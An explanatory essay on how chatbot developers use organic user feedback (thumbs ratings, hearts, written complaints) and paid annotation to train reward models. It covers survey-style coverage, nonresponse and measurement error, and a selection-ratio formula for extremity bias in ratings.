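# Organic User Feedback and Curated Annotation: Whom They Represent and How Well They Judge

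## The two sources of judgment and the terms for comparing them

Chatbot developers have no formula for a good answer, so they learn what makes an answer good from two groups of people who judge responses. Some users of a live product choose to click a thumbs up or thumbs down under a response, without pay. Their judgments are *organic feedback*. Developers also recruit annotators (whom papers also call labelers, raters or trainers), usually for pay, to judge responses under written instructions. This is *curated annotation*. Annotators usually judge responses to other people's requests.

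Developers can use both kinds of judgment to train a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score responses without a human present. The scores then help to train or test the chatbot. If the judges misread something or came from a narrow group, the reward model will tend to reproduce their errors or their group's preferences.

Developers trained models on annotators' judgments before they turned to feedback from users. Researchers had developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) described trainers who ranked responses for the reward model and encouraged users to report bad outputs through the interface. As of May 2023, that interface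 had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response and a text box that opened after a click, according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Users who regenerated a response could also mark the new one as better, worse or the same, an early form of the comparison prompt (an in-product request to choose the better of two responses). By 2025, OpenAI was using preferences from side-by-side comparisons to test new models on small groups of users, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

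### One response, two routes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a note to her manager requesting Friday off. She wants two lines. The chatbot writes a formal 250-word letter, and she clicks thumbs down.

The developer's log now holds the conversation, the letter and one click. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta turned such records into reward models for its social chat characters. They trained a separate classifier for most of the user signals they tried, among them thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user kept talking. Each classifier takes the conversation x and the response y and computes a score u(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training minimises

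−[s · log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

where s is 1 if the signal occurred and 0 if it did not. For the thumbs-down classifier, the letter is a 1. For the thumbs-up classifier it is a 0, and so is any response in the training data that a user read, liked and left alone. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the same coding for heart reactions on Meta's assistant: 1 for a response with a heart, 0 for a response without one. Silence, in other words, goes into the training data as a "no".

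A click can also bypass the reward model. When OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small share of its users, it looks at aggregate measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down. Each click counts toward a rate that the developer can compare with the existing model's rate.

The same letter can also reach an annotator. The developer samples the conversation from the log, removes personal details, generates a second response (say, a three-line note) and shows the annotator both responses with the original request. The annotator knows nothing about this manager or this office. If the guidelines emphasize completeness and a professional tone, the annotator may well choose the letter that the user rejected.

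Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, because one ranking yields many pairs: four responses make six pairs, nine make 36. Their reward model gives each response a score r, and for every pair the training minimises

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, a labeler has a 50% chance of preferring either response. A difference of 1 raises the chance of preferring the higher-scored response to about 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to about 88%. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether both responses were poor. A thumbs down, by contrast, marks one response as bad but doesn't show what would have been better. To measure how good each response was on its own, Ouyang and colleagues also collected overall quality ratings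 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their main evaluation was still comparative, and labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model (the retrained GPT-3) to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

### Representativeness and quality

The two Meta teams seem to disagree about which source deserves more trust, but both can be right because they are addressing different problems. Han and colleagues were concerned with whom the data represents, and turned to users because expert annotators who follow guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Nie and colleagues were concerned with how reliable a single judgment is. They made annotators' comparisons the main component of their reward and gave user signals a supporting role because those signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

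*Representativeness* is about whose experiences are in the data, and in what proportions. *Quality* is about whether the person making each judgment knew enough to make it, took care over it and judged the right thing. Survey researchers have long made the same distinction. *The total survey error framework*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, separates problems of "who you talk to" from problems of "what you learn from those conversations". Either kind of problem can ruin a survey, even if the other is absent.

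A made-up example shows how a source can represent every user and still judge poorly. A chatbot answers 1,000 requests in a day, 700 for help with writing and 300 about tax. It does well on 630 of the writing requests and gets 180 of the tax answers right, so its true success rate is 81%. Suppose every user rates the answer. The people who wanted help with writing judge it correctly, but those who asked about tax cannot spot errors and approve of every answer. The thumbs-up rate is then 930 in 1,000, or 93%, which is 12 points too high even though the sample includes every user.

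Next, the developer hires accountants to check the tax answers. They make no mistakes and report a success rate of 60%. That figure is exactly right for tax answers but 21 points too low for the product as a whole, because the accountants never saw the writing requests. To correct the users' figure, the developer needs better-informed judges, since recruiting more users of the same kind would leave it at 93%. Checking each tax answer twice would not correct the accountants' figure either; for that, the developer needs ratings on a wider set of requests.

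A project can combine features of both sources. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk with chatbots about topics of their own choosing and rate the responses on a sliding scale. Recruitment was as deliberate as in any annotation project. The team matched its British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. The judging was closer to organic feedback, because participants had no guidelines on what counts as a good response and made *first-party judgments*, which are judgments of answers to their own requests. The annotator with the letter to the manager makes a *third-party judgment*, since the request was someone else's. PRISM fits neither category neatly, which is a good reason to look first at who judged the responses in a dataset and how, and only then at whether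 the dataset is called organic or curated.

### Naming the target population

The *target population* is the set of messages, users or people that the feedback is supposed to represent. A developer has to specify it before anyone can tell whether the data are skewed.

In another invented example, five employees of a letting agency use a chatbot to draft letters to tenants. One of them sends 80 messages and is satisfied with 72 of the responses. The other four each send five messages and are satisfied with two of the responses. Fifteen tenants receive the letters, and each finds one letter in five acceptable.

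| Average over | Calculation | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | (72 + 8) of 100 | 80% |
| Users | (90% + 4 × 40%) ÷ 5 | 50% |
| Everyone affected | (5 × 50% + 15 × 20%) ÷ 20 | 27.5% |

All three figures are correct. The first might suit an engineer predicting how users will react to the next response, and the second a manager estimating how many employees will keep using the tool. Only the third includes the tenants, who have no feedback button to click.

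Ouyang and colleagues discuss this problem in their own data. Their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who may want something different from what their end users want. For instance, a customer might prefer a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The model may also affect people who never use it. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that their labelers or customers were the right source of preferences.

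In practice, developers often settle the target population while preparing the data, through steps that look routine. Ouyang and colleagues allowed at most 200 prompts per user ID, which shifts the average partway from counting each message equally towards counting each user equally. Nie and colleagues capped each chat character at 3% of the conversations and made sure that at least 10% of their samples were opening turns. On other dimensions, they matched their samples either to actual traffic or to target levels set in advance. These choices are reasonable, but they mean that annotators, however well they judge, are judging a population the developer has constructed.

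### Three kinds of error

Survey research has terms for the ways a sample can fail to represent a chosen target population. The standard example is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which Bit by Bit describes in its section on representation. The magazine mailed ballots to 10 million Americans, got 2.4 million back and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won in a landslide.

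The magazine had taken most of its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, and in 1936 people with telephones and cars were wealthier and leaned towards Landon. Voters with neither had little chance of receiving a ballot. This is *coverage error*, which occurs when some members of the target population could never have been asked. Organic feedback leaves out everyone who does not use the product, including people who tried it and left, and people who only meet its output second-hand, like the tenants. In curated annotation, coverage error can occur in both the choice of annotators and the source of the requests. The contractors of 2022 were mostly English speakers from a few places. Their requests came largely from people whom OpenAI had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

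*Nonresponse error* arises when people who could have answered did not, and differ from those who did. Only 24% of the people who received a *Digest* ballot returned it, and Landon's supporters were more likely to do so. Nonresponse is the main weakness of organic feedback. Han and colleagues found a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, a far lower rate than the *Digest*'s. Low response does no harm if the silent users feel the same as the rest, but researchers cannot check this from a log of clicks alone. Paid annotators answer most of what they receive, but they also leave gaps. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear, and generally to skip those beyond their expertise, so vague and specialised requests are probably less common in the data than in real use.

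More data fixes neither problem, because a larger sample reduces random error but not systematic bias. The usual margin of error doesn't help much either, since it covers only the error from random sampling. Neither the *Digest* poll, which went to everybody on its list, nor a thumbs button under every response involves random sampling. A developer with millions of clicks can therefore report a thumbs-up rate to several decimal places and still be wrong about how satisfied its users are.

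The third kind, *measurement error*, occurs when answers don't capture what they were meant to measure, and it affects both sources. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the survey framework to the traces people leave on online platforms, stresses that researchers must define what they want to measure and then establish how their data relate to it. That link can be loose for clicks, so a developer who uses them to measure helpfulness will partly measure users' mood. Han and colleagues noticed that users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, and that their reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores because people seldom react warmly to a refusal.

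Annotators make mistakes too. They can misread what the user wanted, as with the letter, or reward something that merely accompanies quality. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's early wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. Averaging many labels cancels out random errors, but it doesn't remove a preference for length that most trainers share. This limits the usual assumption, set out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference and that enough labels will average the noise away.

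For the same reason, agreement among annotators is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which shows that they were fairly consistent but is little evidence that they were right. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which applies the survey framework to language model testing, distinguishes the reliability of a set of judgments, which its method estimates, from their correctness, which requires outside evidence. Forty annotators with the same guidelines could all prefer the 250-word letter even though the user wanted two lines.

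## Measuring how many responses are rated and who rates them

A developer can measure nonresponse before knowing whether it does any harm. The *response rate* is the number of units with a rating divided by the number that could have had one. A unit may be a response, a conversation or a user, and the same clicks give very different rates depending on which the developer counts.

### Counting responses, conversations and users

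Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant in Google's internal code editor. The 372 developers in their sample sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers clicked one on about 200 answers in about 120 conversations.

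Developers therefore rated about 0.6% of answers (200 of 36,000) and left ratings in about 2% of conversations (120 of 6,300). Nam and colleagues don't report what share of developers left ratings, but it can't be more than 32% (120 of 372), and it would be lower if some developers left ratings in several conversations.

The right unit depends on how the developer wants to use the feedback. A team that trains a reward model on single responses needs the rate per response. If the team wants to say its users are happy, it also needs to know how many of them have ever rated a response.

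Comparing the units can also show whether ratings bunch together. If the 200 ratings had landed on answers at random, they would have fallen in nearly 200 different conversations. They fell in 120, so a developer who rated one answer often rated another in the same conversation. (Whether a few heavy users supply most of the ratings is a separate check.)

The denominator needs to be chosen carefully. Nam and colleagues sampled only people who had made more than ten requests, to exclude newcomers who were just trying the tool, so their 0.6% doesn't cover those lighter users. A developer should also exclude any response that appeared without a feedback button, since nobody could have rated it. Those responses fall under coverage error and should be counted separately.

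The rate also depends on which ratings are counted. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 40,000 sessions from a large Chinese assistant that they do not name (many of them work on Yuanbao, Tencent's assistant). They found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16% of sessions. This figure leaves out likes, so comparing it with Cider Chat's 2% does not show that Chinese users rate less. The users had also opted in to sharing their logs, and volunteers may click more or less often than everyone else.

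Low rating rates can still produce a lot of data. Hong and colleagues gathered about 17,000 responses with explicit ratings to train a model that predicts what users will like. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If users rated only one response in a thousand, they would still produce 2.6 million ratings a day. As with the *Literary Digest* ballots, though, we could not learn from the number of ratings what users thought of the other 99.9% of responses.

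### Feedback that users write in the chat

Users also tell the chatbot that it is wrong, or thank it, without clicking a rating button. Researchers can search conversations for such remarks, and they find them at much higher rates than clicks.

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from roughly a million ChatGPT conversations, of which 38,992 (3.89%) contained feedback. Users wrote all of this feedback in the conversation itself, so the 3.89% does not measure how often they gave a thumbs rating.

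Cider Chat allows a comparison of clicked and written feedback within one product. Nam and colleagues had a language model read each follow-up message for signs of how the developer felt about the previous answer. It labelled about 8% of all messages as positive or negative, more than 13 times the share with a click. The labels matched human judgments in 75% of the cases that two of the researchers checked. There were about seven negative messages for every positive one, and Nam and colleagues suggest this is because a complaint can get the user a better answer, while praise usually gets nothing.

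The Chinese logs show a similar gap. Hong and colleagues counted 199 complaints and 187 dismissals in the text of the same 40,000 sessions, about six times the number of dislikes. Most users who expressed annoyance apparently did so without using the dislike button.

| Product or dataset | Signal | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | Heart | Message | About 0.1% |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | Message | 0.6% |
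| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | Conversation | 2% |
| Unnamed Chinese assistant | Dislike only | Session | 0.16% |
| Cider Chat | Positive or negative wording | Message | 8% |
| WildFeedback | Feedback in the text | Conversation | 3.89% |

No two products in this table share both a signal and a unit, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does give a rough sense of scale, showing that clicks are rare in every product.

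### A survey of ChatGPT users in 2023

Logs record how often people click but seldom who they are or why they click. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about both in May 2023, six months after its launch. They posted the survey on their own social media accounts and on forums for programmers and ChatGPT enthusiasts. They also recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, after asking candidates there whether they used chatbots and had submitted feedback.

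Of the respondents, 76% said they had given a thumbs up or down at some point, but this isn't a response rate, because Cooper and Zafiroglu deliberately recruited such people. They warn that their sample doesn't statistically represent any group, whether ChatGPT users in general or the users who give feedback. Over three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. More than half lived in continental Europe and fewer than 5% in North America. About 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT.

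ChatGPT's users have also changed since then. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the first months after launch, compared with 48% in June 2025. Even a perfect sample from May 2023 would describe a different population from today's, so the survey is most useful as historical evidence and a source of hypotheses.

Frequent users may rate more. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumb, and that people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. They class both links as weak. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.17 for daily use and 0.15 for AI experience. Squaring 0.17 gives about 0.03, so frequency of use accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in who had ever clicked. Age and gender had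 no detectable link with clicking. These were among 40 relationships they tested, eight of which remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The link with daily use may exist only because daily users see more responses, not because they are more willing to rate them. Suppose that every user has a 1 in 200 chance of rating any given response. Someone who has seen 10 responses has a 5% chance of having rated at least one, while someone who has seen 500 has a 92% chance. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer needs to know what share of the responses they see each group of users rates. A survey that asks whether people have ever rated a response doesn't measure this.

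How often people say they rate responses is also hard to reconcile with the logs. Of the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, whereas the developers at Google rated 2% of their conversations. Some of the difference must come from the products and how participants were recruited, but people may also overestimate how often they click. Cooper and Zafiroglu caution that users' reports may differ from what they did.

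### Why people rate, and why they don't

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked only the 152 respondents who had written a comment why they gave feedback. The most common motive, by a wide margin, was to contribute to AI development. Commenting on a particular use, reporting bugs and suggesting new features came next. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the named motives, although OpenAI had asked users at the launch to report harmful outputs. The survey doesn't show why people click a thumb without writing anything, which is probably how most ratings are given.

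People who want to help build AI have a good reason to write careful bug reports. Enthusiasts are more likely to have this motive than people who want a recipe, so developers may learn a lot about bugs from comments but fairly little about ordinary use.

The reasons for staying silent may be more useful. Seventy-eight respondents who had used none of the feedback features explained why:

| Main reason | People | Share |
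|---|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 | 34.6% |
| Lacked time or interest | 21 | 26.9% |
| Satisfied, and saw no need | 17 | 21.8% |
| Did not know how to give feedback | 7 | 9.0% |
| Other | 5 | 6.4% |
| Dissatisfied, but expected no improvement | 1 | 1.3% |

Seventy-eight people from an unrepresentative sample can't establish how common each reason is. But their answers show that an unrated response can mean several things, which is a problem for any training method that records it as a "no". The 27 people who had never noticed the buttons expressed no opinion, and the 17 satisfied ones would have said yes.

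Developers can also partly fix lack of awareness by making the buttons easier to find. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed users a comparison prompt. A more visible request like this should reach people who would never have looked for a button. It will also change who rates, so a rise in the thumbs-up rate after a redesign may not be due to any change in the model.

### Four barriers to useful feedback

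Some users want to give feedback but can't do it well. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they did when a conversation with a chatbot went wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience with complex tasks. The interviews dealt with feedback that people type into the chat.

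Sharma and colleagues sorted the answers with the help of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which ask speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They arrived at four barriers, each of which involves a failing of the chatbot and a reaction by the user:

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the goal. Users repeat themselves for a while, then start a new chat or do the job themselves.
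- **Verifiability.** The chatbot invents facts or references. Users who are short of time skim the answer and accept it.
- **Communication.** The chatbot seldom asks what the user meant, and users struggle to put into words what is wrong.
- **Informativeness.** The chatbot does more or less than the user asked for. Users reply with a bare "try again" and don't explain what to change.

Four of the five inexperienced users had not realised that they could give feedback, which fits the most common answer in the 2023 survey. The barriers probably affect clicks as well. A user who abandons a chat in frustration is unlikely to go back and press thumbs down, and someone who skims an invented reference may well press thumbs up.

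To see whether a better interface would help, Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that let users highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel in which the model asked questions to make a vague complaint more specific. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, in random order, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers then coded every message in which a participant criticised or guided the output.

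| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Messages that said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Messages with clear wording | 78% | 85% (difference not significant) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The first two gains are large, but a sample of 20 people is too small to estimate them precisely. The paper's standard errors imply that plausible values for the true gain range from about 5 to 47 percentage points for references to the goal, and from about 16 to 34 points for specific requests. The increase in length is harder to interpret because FeedbackGPT attached the highlighted passage to each comment, so some of the extra characters may be quotation. Participants' ratings of their own productivity and of the final text hardly changed, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of finding the right feedback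 was still on them.

The participants were volunteers who already knew chatbots, recruited largely through technology companies and universities, and the tasks required them to give feedback before they could finish. The experiment is decent evidence that tools for pointing at a passage make comments more specific. It does not show that more people would comment in a live product, where they can close the window. If the extra effort puts casual users off, these tools could even narrow the group of people who respond.

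### What to log

To find out who rates, an operator needs a record of every response that users could have rated, including all the ones they ignored. A log of clicks contains only the numerator. Each record should have a pseudonymous user ID, a conversation ID, the time, whether the buttons were visible, whether the product asked for a rating, and what the user did. It should also describe the user and the situation:

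| Field | What to record | Why rates may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | Date of first use | Newcomers may not have noticed the buttons |
| Plan | Free or paid, on that day | Paying users may have more at stake |
| Language | Language of the message and of the menus | Users may not understand the labels |
| Task | Broad category of request | Some tasks make errors easier to notice |
| Device | Phone, browser or desktop app | A small screen may hide the buttons |

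A large operator can measure most of this. Chatterji and colleagues had each user's date of first use, country, plan on each day and self-reported age band. They also used a language model to sort messages into categories, so no researcher had to read them.

One of their results shows why the task belongs on the list. They separate *asking* (requesting information or advice) from *doing* (requesting that the chatbot produce something, such as an email), and asking messages get better direct user feedback. Some of that gap could come from who clicks. If people who want a finished email click only when it is wrong, while people with a question also click to say thanks, doing will look worse even if both groups are equally happy. An automated classifier of user satisfaction also rated asking higher, which makes it less likely that clicking habits explain the whole gap. An operator with response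 rates for each task could check directly whether those habits differ.

Suppose a hypothetical product gives 40,000 responses on desktop computers and 60,000 on phones. Desktop users rate 320 of theirs (0.8%) and phone users rate 120 (0.2%), so desktops account for 40% of the responses but 73% of the ratings. Suppose also that 70% of desktop responses and 90% of phone responses satisfy the user, and that the people who rate are typical of users on their device. True satisfaction is then 82%, but only about 75% of ratings will be thumbs-up. The overall response rate of 0.44% does not show that desktop users are overrepresented, and the operator can see this only by calculating the rate for each device.

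It would be reassuring, but not conclusive, if every group rated responses equally often. Within each group, people with very good or very bad experiences may be more likely to click (extremity bias), and none of these fields records how users who gave no rating felt.

The log will also have gaps. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of training, said they were under 18 or were not logged in, as well as deleted conversations and closed accounts. Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but some may remove dissatisfied people in particular. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use Cider Chat in the next four (a correlation of 0.15, which Nam and colleagues call low). An operator who can't keep the conversations of people who leave can still record how many left and how many of them had ever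 rated a response.

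## Testing whether extreme experiences are over-reported

If ratings have extremity bias, they are *missing not at random*, meaning the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Much of the evidence for this bias comes from shops and entertainment websites, which collected voluntary ratings long before chatbots existed.

### Why star ratings form a J

A bar chart of Amazon's star ratings looks roughly like the letter J, with a short bar at one star, even shorter bars in the middle and a tall one at five. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) analyzed more than 4.2 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. In each category, between 72% and 78% of the ratings were four or five stars. Products that averaged about three stars also had most of their ratings at the two ends, because many buyers loved them and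 others thought they were terrible.

Hu and colleagues propose two causes. *Purchasing bias* arises because people buy what they expect to like. Someone who hates horror films seldom buys one and so seldom gives one a low rating, which raises the average. *Under-reporting bias* arises because buyers with moderate views don't bother to write reviews, while others want to "brag or moan". This leaves few moderate ratings and can move the average in either direction. Alternatively, buyers' opinions might really be that divided, or people might exaggerate when they write reviews.

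To find out, the researchers gave 66 students a music CD and asked them all to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon, and 60 did.

| Rating of the same CD | Students | Amazon reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 3% | Almost half |
| One star | 7% | 17% |
| Two to four stars | About 90% | Under 40% |
| Average | 3.12 | 3.54 |

The students' ratings formed a single hump around the middle. Those who felt more strongly about the CD also said they were more willing to post a review on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

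This is good evidence that reviews can miss many moderate opinions because the people who hold them don't post, but it comes from one CD and 60 students. Unlike Amazon's reviewers, the students had not chosen the CD or decided to review it, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap each bias explains.

A chatbot developer needs to separate purchasing bias from under-reporting bias. If the target population is the messages of current users, purchasing bias isn't an error, since all those messages come from people who chose to use the product. It becomes an error when the developer wants to know what people who left or never used the product would think. Under-reporting bias is a problem in both cases.

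### Separating the choice of product from the choice to rate

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, isolated under-reporting with an experiment in which 149 master's students reviewed a restaurant and 158 reviewed a book. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read. The other group reviewed one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Students in both groups had picked their own restaurants and books, so purchasing bias could not explain a difference between the groups. Ratings in the first group clustered at four stars, while those in the second were more often extreme.

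The same paper shows that the J shape is common but not universal. Schoenmueller and colleagues gathered over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and calculated each platform's *polarity*, the share of its ratings at the two ends of the scale. If ratings were spread evenly over five stars, polarity would be 40%, so the paper calls a platform polar if it exceeds that. More than two thirds of the platforms were polar, but polarity was below 30% on RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix.

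Much of this variation depends on how selective reviewers are. The number of reviews that the average reviewer had written explained 39% of the differences in polarity between platforms. People who review nearly everything they try also review the forgettable things. Among people who had reviewed the same restaurant on Yelp, one-star and five-star ratings made up 57% of the reviews by infrequent reviewers and 36% of those by frequent ones.

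Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, came closer to the test a chatbot developer needs, because they had voluntary and requested ratings from the same people. They studied LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service that let listeners rate each song from one to five as it played. In 2006, they recruited listeners through a link in the player and asked each to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Participants could first play a 30-second clip of each song.

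For the 5,400 participants with at least ten earlier ratings, Marlin and colleagues compared these answers with the ratings the same listeners had previously chosen to give songs in the pool. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a participant rated a song they had already rated in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well, so listeners had not simply become harsher when asked. Most of the difference must therefore have come from which songs people had rated. Exposure explains some of this, since listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked and would seldom have heard songs they hated.

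Marlin and colleagues also asked listeners how often they rated songs, depending on how they felt about them:

| Feeling about the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Hate | 78% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Like | 73% |
| Love | 94% |

The 2023 survey of ChatGPT users suggested that people may overestimate how often they rate, so the reported frequencies are doubtful. But the dip for songs they felt less strongly about is large, and it's hard to see why exaggeration alone would produce it. These listeners also said they rated songs they loved more often than songs they hated.

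### The selection ratio

Thumbs ratings have no middle option, so they can't form a J-shaped distribution. Over-reporting of extreme experiences makes the share of thumbs up too high or too low, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

Suppose a chatbot gives N responses and a share q of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate a fraction a of the responses they receive, and dissatisfied users rate a fraction b. The *selection ratio* r is b ÷ a, or how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. If satisfied users who rate always click thumbs up, and dissatisfied ones always click thumbs down, then

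thumbs up = N × q × a

thumbs down = N × (1 − q) × b

Let p be the share of ratings that are thumbs up. Dividing the first line by the second gives

p ÷ (1 − p) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × (a ÷ b)

Writing odds(x) for x ÷ (1 − x), and r for b ÷ a, we can rearrange this as

**odds(q) = r × odds(p)**

Suppose 80% of 1,000,000 responses are satisfactory. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the 800,000 good responses, giving 4,000 thumbs up, and dissatisfied users rate 2% of the 200,000 bad ones, giving 4,000 thumbs down. The developer therefore sees 50% approval. Here r is 4 and odds(p) is 1, so odds(q) is 4, which corresponds to the true figure of 80%.

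N cancels out of the formula, so only the ratio of the two rates matters. If a more prominent button made everyone ten times more likely to click, the developer would get 40,000 thumbs up and 40,000 thumbs down, and the feedback would still be 50% positive. The next table keeps true satisfaction at 80% and changes only the selection ratio.

| Selection ratio r | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| 1/4 (satisfied users rate more) | 94% |
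| 1/2 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 29% |

Comparing two models is safer than relying on the absolute figures. If r is the same for both, the better model will still have the higher share of thumbs up, apart from random error. But the gap in thumbs-up share can misrepresent the gap in true satisfaction. With r at 4, raising true satisfaction from 80% to 84% would raise the thumbs-up share from 50% to about 57%.

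### The same clicking habits can produce opposite errors

Extremity bias can push r above or below 1 even if users are as ready to praise as to complain, so r doesn't necessarily reflect a fixed trait of users, such as a tendency to complain.

Imagine two chatbots that each give 100,000 responses. Users of both rate 2% of the responses they find excellent or terrible and 0.2% of those they find fine or slightly disappointing. The chatbots differ only in how they succeed and fail:

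| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Fine | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Slightly disappointing | 0 | 20,000 |
| Terrible | 10,000 | 0 |
| True satisfaction | 90% | 80% |
| Thumbs up | 720 | 700 |
| Thumbs down | 200 | 40 |
| Share of thumbs up | 78% | 95% |
| Selection ratio r | 2.5 | 0.23 |

A satisfies more of its users, but B has by far the better ratings, because its failures are too mild for most people to report. A developer who relied on the thumbs would choose B. (A might still be the worse product if its terrible answers do serious harm, but the thumbs-up share doesn't measure that either.)

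This example also shows that the reassurance about comparing models has limits. If a new version makes subtle errors where the old one made obvious ones, r will fall, and the new version's ratings can rise even if it satisfies no more users.

### Which way chatbot ratings lean

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) claim that users give feedback far more often because something broke than because something delighted them. As evidence, they cite a live deployment in which only 34% of the feedback was positive, although they put its true quality at 83%. If both figures were right and selection explained the whole gap, users would be about 9.5 times as likely to give feedback after a bad experience as after a good one (r ≈ 9.5).

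The 83% is weak support, though. It is an estimate from Morandi and Viswanathan's own earlier filing, and when they later tested that filing's core method on simulated feedback, its 95% intervals missed the true figure in all 50 trials. They also mention a ratio of 28 to 1 in the same deployment, but the ratio compares types of interaction, not dissatisfied users with satisfied ones.

For their improved method, they assume that dissatisfied users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. They argue that any operator can get this information from a dashboard by seeing how heavily thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. I don't think this works, because the balance of clicks depends on the chatbot's quality as well as on r.

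The clicks on the million responses were evenly balanced even though r was 4. Morandi and Viswanathan explain that each topic supplies two counts (how many ratings, and how many of them were positive) but has three unknowns (true quality and the two rating rates), so the counts alone can't determine all three.

A wrong assumption about r can also make the estimate less accurate. In a simulation where satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the model that included the assumption was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain share of thumbs up.

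Typed messages provide better evidence that users complain more readily than they praise. In Google's Cider Chat, for example, negative messages outnumbered positive ones seven to one. If at least half of the answers were satisfactory, the formula gives an r of 7 or more for these messages. This estimate is rough because it relies on imperfect automatic labels. It also may not apply to thumbs, since a typed complaint can lead to a better answer, while a thumbs down usually leaves the user with the same bad one.

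Star ratings lean towards praise, but thumbs ratings may not. Reviews are public, and Schoenmueller and colleagues cite research in which people shared less negative information when they addressed a large audience, to avoid looking bad. A thumbs down goes only to the developer, so users have less reason to hold back. Sellers and their rivals also post fake public reviews, which earlier studies found to be more extreme than genuine ones.

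A product can reverse the lean by giving users a different reason to rate. On LaunchCast, ratings influenced what a listener's station played next, so listeners had a reason to rate songs they loved. A chatbot that remembered which answers a user liked might encourage praise in the same way. If a thumbs down opened a long form while a thumbs up took one click, some dissatisfied users would probably give up, and r would fall.

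Feedback also depends on which buttons are available and when users are asked. The hearts on Meta's assistant could record only approval. ChatGPT's early comparison prompt appeared after a user had regenerated a response, so it reached many people who had just been dissatisfied with the first one. The two methods could give very different impressions of the same product on the same day.

A developer therefore can't tell the direction of the bias from the thumbs-up share alone. If 34% of ratings are positive, the chatbot may be good but get few ratings from satisfied users, or it may be bad. The developer needs an estimate of q that does not depend on who volunteers a rating.

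### The random-request test

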